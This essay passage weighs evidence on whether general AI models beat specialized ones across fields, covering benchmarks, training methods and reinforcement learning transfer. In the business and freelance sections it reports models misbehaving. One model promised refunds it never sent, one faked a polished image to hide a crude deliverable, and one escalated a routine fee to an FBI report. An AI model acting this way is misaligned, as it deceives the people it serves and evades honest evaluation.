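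### Narrow skills that need broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) dropped the assumption of independence in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They asked whether developers could build strong specialized systems without first training general ones, and found a case in which broad training was necessary.

Their network again had to determine whether certain digits contained an odd number of ones. Four easy puzzles each covered a different group of four digits, and a hard one covered all 16. Someone who can solve the easy puzzles can use their answers to solve the hard one. For example, if the numbers of ones in the four groups are odd, even, odd and odd, the total is odd, because an odd number of groups (three) have odd counts.

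Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on only the hard puzzle did. Those networks failed because they lacked the easier skills that would have made the hard puzzle learnable. They had as many examples as they could use, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

This is a stronger argument for broad training than Ngo's, since it would apply even to jobs with unlimited data. But the puzzle is an extreme case, because a network that takes account of only 15 of the 16 digits does no better than guessing, so training gives it no signal that it is close. Most jobs reward partial success. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

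The broad training was also fairly narrow, since it covered exactly the four skills that the hard puzzle required. A developer who knew this could have taught them one by one. Training on everything is more useful when nobody knows which skills a job requires. This is plausibly true of a chief executive's job, since she may not be able to explain how she knew that a deal would fail.

The researchers also tried to make specialized models by cutting parts out of general ones. This was harder in the puzzle networks because different skills were often entangled rather than stored in separate places. Even after they cut as much as they could while keeping one hard skill, a little retraining often brought back part of another skill they had meant to remove. They also reduced a language model with about a billion weights to a specialist in Python. After a little retraining, removing parts at random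 worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python.

This does not show that the model has a single general method, because a network can spread many narrow skills across the same weights. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. They write that if general models are collections of narrow skills, developers should in principle be able to extract competent specialists from them. But a specialist as strong as a general model could be hard to make if general models rely mostly on one unified method.

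### Tracing answers back to the training data

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to see which training documents its answers depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer would change if a document were removed from its training data and the model were retrained. Retraining the model for each of millions of documents would take far too much computation. The researchers ranked 5 million passages of pretraining text by their estimated effect on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or solving simple equations.

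For factual questions, the models relied on particular documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The researchers did find passages in the sample with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these ranked lower.

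The most influential passages for mathematical questions often showed how to solve the problem. For the slope questions, they included formulas and code for calculating a slope. A passage that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. This pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

These models had therefore learned procedures, which are broader than memorized answers but much narrower than a general ability to reason. Passages that helped with slopes did not usually help with arithmetic. Code was influential for all three types of question, so it may teach something more general, but Ruis and colleagues did not find out what.

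Their sample was a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents containing the exact answers, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also studied only pretraining and only mathematics that the models could already do reliably. Models might rely on memory much more on harder problems.

Other researchers have tested procedures more directly by training models on data that contains no facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of sequence improved different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a short early stage of such training helped models learn language, code and mathematics afterward. These results are encouraging for Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core, because the models gained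 something useful without memorizing facts. But if each kind of data improves only certain skills, the core may be a collection of narrow procedures.

### New tasks from old skills

A model can do new tasks by combining narrow skills, even if it has no single general method. With 1,000 such skills, there are about 166 million possible combinations of three, and training could include only a fraction of the useful ones. For example, deciding whether to close a factory might require reading accounts, predicting how the staff will react, and estimating what a competitor will do. A model that had learned each of these skills elsewhere might make a good decision without having practiced decisions of that kind.

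This would count as generalization in Ngo's sense, which does not depend on how a model stores what it knows. A generally trained model and a collection of separately trained programs could therefore both contain thousands of narrow skills. The important difference would be whether they can combine those skills on a task nobody planned for.

It is unclear how freely models can combine skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which two skills can be combined only if they occur together often enough in the training text. If real models work like this, they will handle new mixtures of familiar combinations but struggle when a job requires two skills that people rarely write about together. In the puzzle experiments, skills from the four easy puzzles made it possible for networks to learn the hard puzzle that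 combined them, but the networks also trained on the hard puzzle. The experiments therefore don't show whether models can combine skills without practicing the combination.

Combining learned skills also cannot supply one that is missing altogether. Most of what a chief executive does probably closely resembles things described in text about business, politics and history. Some of it may not, such as judging from a colleague's manner in a private meeting that a project is in more trouble than the reports indicate. People seldom write such judgments down, and even more rarely record whether they were right.

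## General models against specialized systems, field by field

In 2020 Ngo expected direct training to beat generalization at driving and perhaps to make substantial progress in medicine, law and mathematics, but to lose to generalization in jobs such as running a company. Six years later there is evidence on all of these, but few of the comparisons are fair. The general model is usually newer and larger than the specialized one, and its developer rarely discloses how much it trained the model on the task. Without that information, we can't tell whether the general model won through transfer or direct training.

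### Driving

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best-documented safety record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crash that automated cars have, summarizes two comparisons with human drivers by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. In the first, Waymo's cars drove 7.1 million miles without a human driver and had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The second, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, and its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

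Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, so having new, well-equipped cars could explain only a small part of the difference.

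Waymo's own researchers took part in these studies, and the company operates only in areas it has prepared for. It had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, which is too few to compare death rates. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only two or three deaths over that distance. For crashes and injuries, though, "superhuman" seems a fair description within the areas where Waymo operates.

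Waymo's current system is partly general. In December 2025 the company described two components that work together. One combines data from cameras, lasers and radar to react quickly. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo built from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned on driving data. It helps with rare situations, such as a burning car in the road, where knowledge about fires is more useful than extensive driving experience. Waymo has not published how much worse its cars would drive without Gemini.

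The timing still supports Ngo's forecast. Waymo completed the first 7.1 million miles in October 2023, before Google had released Gemini, so it achieved its low injury rate by training on driving. No general-purpose model has a comparable record on public roads. Both approaches have done less well on other physical tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls autonomous vehicles a notable exception among robots, which still struggle in unstructured environments.

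### Finance, medicine and law

In early 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was financial, including decades of Bloomberg's own archives. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places.

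OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. GPT-4 probably took far more compute to train than BloombergGPT, and its training data may have included many of the same company reports, since these are public. The comparison shows that a financial company gained little by training its own model, but it does not show how much of GPT-4's skill came from text about other subjects.

Medicine has a similar history. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 could beat models with extra medical training. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had such training, had scored 86.5%. Nori's team did not change GPT-4's weights, but their method did use task-specific data. For each question, a program searched MedQA's training set for similar questions and put them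 in the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. GPT-4 then answered several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program took the most common answer.

Google regained the lead in 2024 with Med-Gemini, a medical version of Gemini that scored 91.1%. A lead of one percentage point is weak evidence of which approach is better, especially when the two sides start from different general models.

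Daniel Jeong and colleagues removed that difference in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They compared each medical language model with the model it was adapted from, and chose the best prompt for each separately. With three examples in the prompt, the medical version was better in 12.1% of the comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in the rest. This is about as close as the field has come to a matched comparison, and it suggests that some earlier claims for medical training came from prompts that happened to suit the medical model. The models were public and smaller than GPT-4, and the tests were mostly exam questions.

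In law, the best evidence comes from Harvey, which sells software to law firms and so has a commercial interest in the results. Harvey worked with OpenAI on a model with extra training in case law. In 2025 it reported that seven general models had overtaken its original system on its own test of legal work, less than a year after it introduced the test.

None of the specialized systems in these three fields was purely task-based, since each was either a general language model with additional training or a model whose training text was about half general. Developers gathered some of the data that direct training needs, but general pretraining had already supplied most of what the tests required. Exams also cover only a small part of a doctor's or lawyer's work, so these results do not show whether either approach can automate most of it.

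### Programming

OpenAI made a more revealing comparison because it built both systems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, which OpenAI prepared for one programming contest, with o3, a later model that used no human-designed contest strategy. Both build on o1, a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

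The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students have ten hours to solve six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems to produce o1-ioi. Engineers then designed a procedure around it:

1. Divide each problem into the parts that earn separate points, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
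2. Have the model generate 256 test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit the best-ranked programs, starting with the hardest parts.

With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. So o1-ioi had often written a correct program but had not selected it for submission.

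OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. o3 scored 396, enough for gold within the normal submission limit. It had learned during training to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs.

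Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each addition helped:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training to reason | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after more training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full contest procedure | 2214 | 98th |
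| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialization raised o1's score by 541 points, from 1673 to 2214. The extra training on programming added only 134 of these points, and the engineers' procedure added the other 407. o3 then scored 510 points higher than the specialized o1 without using the procedure.

o3's IOI result is weak evidence of transfer, though people often cite it as a victory for general models. o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1, and OpenAI does not disclose how much of it consisted of programming problems. The IOI version of o3 also had more recent training data, although that data ended before the contest took place. A model that no longer needs hand-built strategies may still depend on direct practice. Programming also has plenty of problems that a program can grade, so even extensive direct practice would fit Ngo's account.

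Hand-built procedures are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Their procedure, which resembles the one for o1-ioi, generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, and ranks them in a tournament.

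### Mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and practiced on millions of problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean for them, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours in all.

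A year later, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Alexander Wei, who led the work at OpenAI, attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when the model runs, and said the method was not specific to the task.

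Google was more open about its preparation. It had trained this version of Gemini on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of well-written solutions, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. That is a lot of direct training for a model that people usually consider general. The startup Harmonic reported that its specialized system Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, had also solved five of the six problems that summer.

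General models had caught up with specialized ones in mathematics by 2025, without clearly overtaking them. They have since begun to do formal proof work, which DeepMind built AlphaProof to do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 1,000 copies of the model converted an existing proof into a form that a computer can check. In 2024, people still had to translate six Olympiad problems into such a form by hand.

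Anthropic also claims that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The solutions would be better evidence of generalization than an Olympiad medal, since they could not have been in the training data. But the company has not disclosed how much the model was trained on mathematics and physics problems with automatically checked answers, and both subjects have many such problems.

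### Where specialized systems still lead

Specialized systems have their clearest lead in board games. In August 2025, o3 won a public chess tournament between general language models. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that it played like an amateur rated about 1,200. Chess programs such as Stockfish are rated above 3,500. Newer models probably play much better than o3 did, but a chess program examines millions of positions a second, and a language model that reasons in words cannot come close. Because the rules are exact, a specialized program can also practice without limit, so it has no shortage of experience that general knowledge could make up for.

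Weather forecasting systems can learn from past measurements instead of exact rules. DeepMind's GenCast learned from about 40 years of global weather records, and in 2024 it beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of the measures its developers compared. That European system is a physical simulation, not a general AI. General language models hardly compete in this field, because a forecast consists of millions of numbers on a grid, and text contains very little about how those numbers change from hour to hour.

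AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory. It also compared related proteins across species, because parts that touch each other tend to evolve together. Its developers built knowledge of three-dimensional geometry into the network. Business Today reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, accurately predicted 28 of 34 virus protein shells. If Mythos did this unaided, a general model has come closer to AlphaFold than most people would have expected in 2020, but if it ran a specialized predictor, the result measures how well it uses such tools.

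All three fields have abundant, unusual data and a clear measure of success. Robotics also has a clear measure of success, but it has much less data because every hour of practice needs a robot or a good simulation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's recent claim that Fable 5.2, a general model, beat most purpose-built systems on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic adds that the model has improved even at robotics tasks it never explicitly trained on.

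This fits Ngo's argument, which predicts that general models will gain first where there is the least to train on directly. However, this is a company's account of its own product, and some of the specialized systems remained ahead. A model "never explicitly trained" on a task may also have practiced similar tasks in other simulators.

### Running a small business

No AI, general or specialized, has shown that it can run a substantial company, so Ngo's best-known forecast remains unsettled. But all the systems people now test on small businesses are general models, and nobody has built a competitive system by training it directly on the records of past businesses.

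Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the startup Andon Labs introduced the best-known simulation, *Vending-Bench*, in 2025. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices. None of this is hard on any single day, so the test mainly measures whether a model can keep pursuing its goal through thousands of small decisions.

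Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and every model broke down in some runs. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee kept leaving its account, tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

Andon Labs made a harder version later that year, which simulates a full year with unreliable suppliers and customers who demand refunds. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the simulated year with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Some of the model's profit came from promising customers refunds that it never sent. A real shop that did this would lose customers. Training a model on the simulation would teach it such habits, which is one of the problems Ngo saw with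 simulating a business.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with people to carry the goods. The shop lost money. Claude let employees talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and did not accept an offer of $100 for drinks that sell for $15. Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning on business decisions might help, which implies that this model had not had much of it.

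In the second phase, the shop used newer models and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to better tools and procedures, such as making the model check its costs before quoting a price. People had supplied some of the business sense, which is the kind of task-specific work that Ngo compared to designing electrical appliances. The shop still made naive mistakes. It was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed price months in advance, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

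In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, describes giving a much newer model more freedom. He asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. The idea sounds plausible, and finding it took several skills that few people combine. But a chief executive is judged on whether customers pay, and it is uncertain whether anyone will pay for the newsletter.

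### Freelance projects

Freelance projects take hours or days, and researchers can compare an AI system's work with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of them for clients. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

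An AI receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the freelancer. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

When its two developers published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Scale Labs, one of the developers, reports on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, that nearly half of the early systems' failures involved poor quality, such as childlike drawings, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Some 3D models of a house changed design from one view to the next.

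The score has since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the November 10 ranking, in which Fable 5.2 came first with 41.3%, or about 99 projects, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Better models are only part of the explanation, because the later systems also had more support than the first ones. The early systems could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models could spend $50 and Fable 5 could spend $150. They had up to 24 hours and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. None of this support was specific to one project.

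Specialized systems also contributed to some of the successes. The first models tested could use separate programs to generate images, speech and video, and they did best at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding data. Asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

An AI judge would probably have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched the human scores. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people had scored it at 6.3%. A developer who used this judge to train a model would often reward fakes. This supports Ngo's view that direct training is difficult for such work, although the problem here is more a lack of reliable grading than a lack of examples.

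On these projects, the models tested by July did no worse, and perhaps slightly better, on work that had taken people longer. This goes against what Ngo told Filan in 2022, that AI would master tasks lasting minutes or hours before longer ones. The models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not do some things that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. The projects are all much shorter than the six months to a year Ngo had in mind for starting a company, so his broader prediction may still be right.

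It is unclear how much the models had practiced this kind of work. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have trained on the private projects, but millions of logos and floor plans are available online, and developers can easily commission more. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that such tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The test leaves out any project that requires talking with the client, which is a large part of a manager's job.

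Work inside an organization has so far proved harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, even the two strongest, which were also the top models on Epoch's index of general capability.

### Open-ended research

Ngo included scientists who reshape their fields among the people whose jobs general systems would learn first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the more modest goal of producing a good conference paper. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. Since neither original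 paper was public, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model, and additional credit for experiments. The researchers gave general research advice but no hints about promising answers.

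The original researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents' literature searches impressed them, and they noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions had expected them to get stuck on errors.

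Most of the failures were errors of judgment. One agent planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, got some encouraging results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the basic design of their studies, the agents added caveats and continued.

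This pattern suggests that skills transferred unevenly, and it fits what developers can easily train. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research question is worth another day's work. However, Anthropic has not disclosed how much practice at machine-learning engineering Opus 4.8 had, so transfer may explain little of its success there. The lack of judgment is harder to explain by the training data, which must have included thousands of good papers, though published papers seldom record which ideas were abandoned, or why.

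Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had already chosen their own way to answer the questions. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% on the freelance projects, about a fifth of Fable 5.2's later score.

Kirgis and colleagues also considered whether direct training could supply the missing judgment. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train models on research, much as they do on programming. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment could not show whether these reviewers would recognize a good one.

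## Whether reinforcement learning on many tasks transfers to new ones

After pretraining, developers train most recent general models on large collections of tasks. They give the model a problem, have a program check its answer, and adjust the weights to make successful answers more likely. This trains the model directly on those tasks, but a large enough collection might also teach skills that carry over to other tasks, which would be generalization in Ngo's sense. If a model improves at accounting after its developers add 5,000 accounting exercises, its new score does not show how much it would have improved without them.

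Ngo's argument depends on the difference. Nobody can write thousands of checkable exercises in running a company, so training on checkable tasks will produce an AI chief executive only if the skills learned transfer to that job.

### One training step

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. Real training problems are usually much harder, but the procedure is the same. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximizing

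J = E[V(x, y)],

where x is the problem, y is everything the model writes, V is the checking program, and E is the average over problems and attempts.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43 here. Each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. It also limits how far one step can change the probabilities.

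If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

When a task involves taking actions, developers supply an environment, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of faulty code. The model clicks or types commands, receives the updated page or output, and continues until it signals that it has finished. A program then checks the result, for instance whether the right item is in the basket. Developers have to build the environment and the check, but they don't have to demonstrate the task.

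### How large the collections are

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published the method it used to train the model. According to *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years without a break, compared with tens of thousands of years to write the text that GPT-3 was trained on.

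Barnett and his coauthors also estimate that reinforcement learning would need tasks containing around 10,000 years of human work to use as much computation as the largest developers were then using for pretraining. That is about 1,000 times the computation DeepSeek-R1 used, and the human work is comparable to the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Barnett and his coauthors run Mechanize, a startup that builds practice environments, so they would profit from this expansion.

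Collections have become more varied since then. DeepSeek reported using more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and spending more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), which Epoch AI published, gives a usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task. At $1,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million, which is little compared with what the largest companies spend on computing.

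The clearest evidence about transfer comes from researchers who trained their own smaller models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish lists of the reinforcement learning tasks they train their models on.

### The precedent of instruction tuning

In 2021 two groups tested whether training on many language tasks would help a model with tasks it hadn't been trained on. They used instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on a mixture of tasks that each begin with a written instruction, such as "Translate this sentence into German". The model learns from examples of correct answers instead of rewards.

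Jason Wei and colleagues at Google sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, including translation, summarization and reading comprehension. To test the model on one group, they trained it only on the others. The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion weights and beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without any examples in the prompt. Training on more groups generally improved performance on the ones left out.

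Victor Sanh and colleagues got a similar result with T0, which had 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. They left four types of task out of its training, including deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and T0 still matched or beat GPT-3 on most of the datasets for those tasks.

Both groups left whole types of task out of training, which tests transfer much better than new questions of a familiar type would. But instruction tuning may have taught the models little about the new tasks. Every test required the model to follow a written instruction, which pretraining on web pages teaches only indirectly. FLAN's results suggest that learning to follow instructions was a large part of the benefit, since instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already looked like ordinary text prediction, such as finishing a sentence. Instruction tuning also made models with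 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the tasks left out of training. Wei's team suspected that learning the training tasks used up these small models' capacity.

### Learning a rule or copying answers

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct answers. They trained an 11-billion-weight model from Meta, which can process text and images, on two tasks whose rules they could change.

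One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use terms like "left" and "slightly right" in the test. In both tests, the prompt included the new rule.

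| Test with the new rule | Before | After fine-tuning on answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual moves that were correct. In every case, reinforcement learning helped and fine-tuning did harm. The two methods still work best together. Chu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model briefly before reinforcement learning, because otherwise its answers were too disorganized for the checking program to use.

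The model improved with training but still solved only 15% of games under the new rule, whereas a person who knew the game would adjust as soon as someone said that a king was worth 13. The new rules also left most of each task unchanged. The gains are evidence that training can produce something more flexible than memorized answers, but this is much narrower than transfer between different kinds of work.

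Fine-tuning may also generalize better than its reputation suggests. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues returned to the card game and found that much of the failure came from using the same instructions throughout training, which meant the model did not need to use them. When the researchers varied the instructions, fine-tuned models handled new rules well.

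*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the explanation in the training data, and proposes closing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. This is plausible because reinforcement learning already filters its own data, since the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on every example, including unsuitable ones.

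### Whether mathematics helps elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning. They found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on written solutions.

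These models differed in many ways besides their training method, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They took one pretrained model with 14 billion weights, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained two versions on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, and the other learned by reinforcement from the final answers alone. The averages below come from four tests of each kind:

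| Type of test | Base model | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The fine-tuned model got better at reasoning but much worse at ordinary tasks. Its instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. The other version improved on all three types of test, although it was trained only on mathematics.

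Much of the average gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the base model scored 10.7 and both trained versions scored over 65. Many of that test's questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing should score above 10.7. Probably the base model often failed to answer in the expected format, and training on mathematics fixed that. Without the planning test, fine-tuning raised the average by less than a point, but reinforcement learning raised it from 36.6 to 46.2, which is still good evidence that training on mathematics transfers to unrelated tasks.

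Huan and colleagues also compared how much each method changed the model. Reinforcement learning changed its choice of words much less than imitating solutions did, and mostly affected words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "but" and "so". Imitation changed many words that had nothing to do with the problem. This may be why reinforcement learning did less damage. It trains the model on text that the model itself produced, so the model can keep most of its habits, whereas fine-tuning trains it to copy another model's habits as well as its mathematics.

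### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might improve a model only by making it use methods it learned in pretraining more often. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A single attempt measures how reliably the model solves problems, while hundreds of attempts give an idea of which problems it can solve at all.

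Reinforcement learning can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@128. Suppose a hypothetical pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@128 on each problem, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. If reinforcement learning raises the model's chance per attempt to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, but average pass@128 falls from 72% to 50%.

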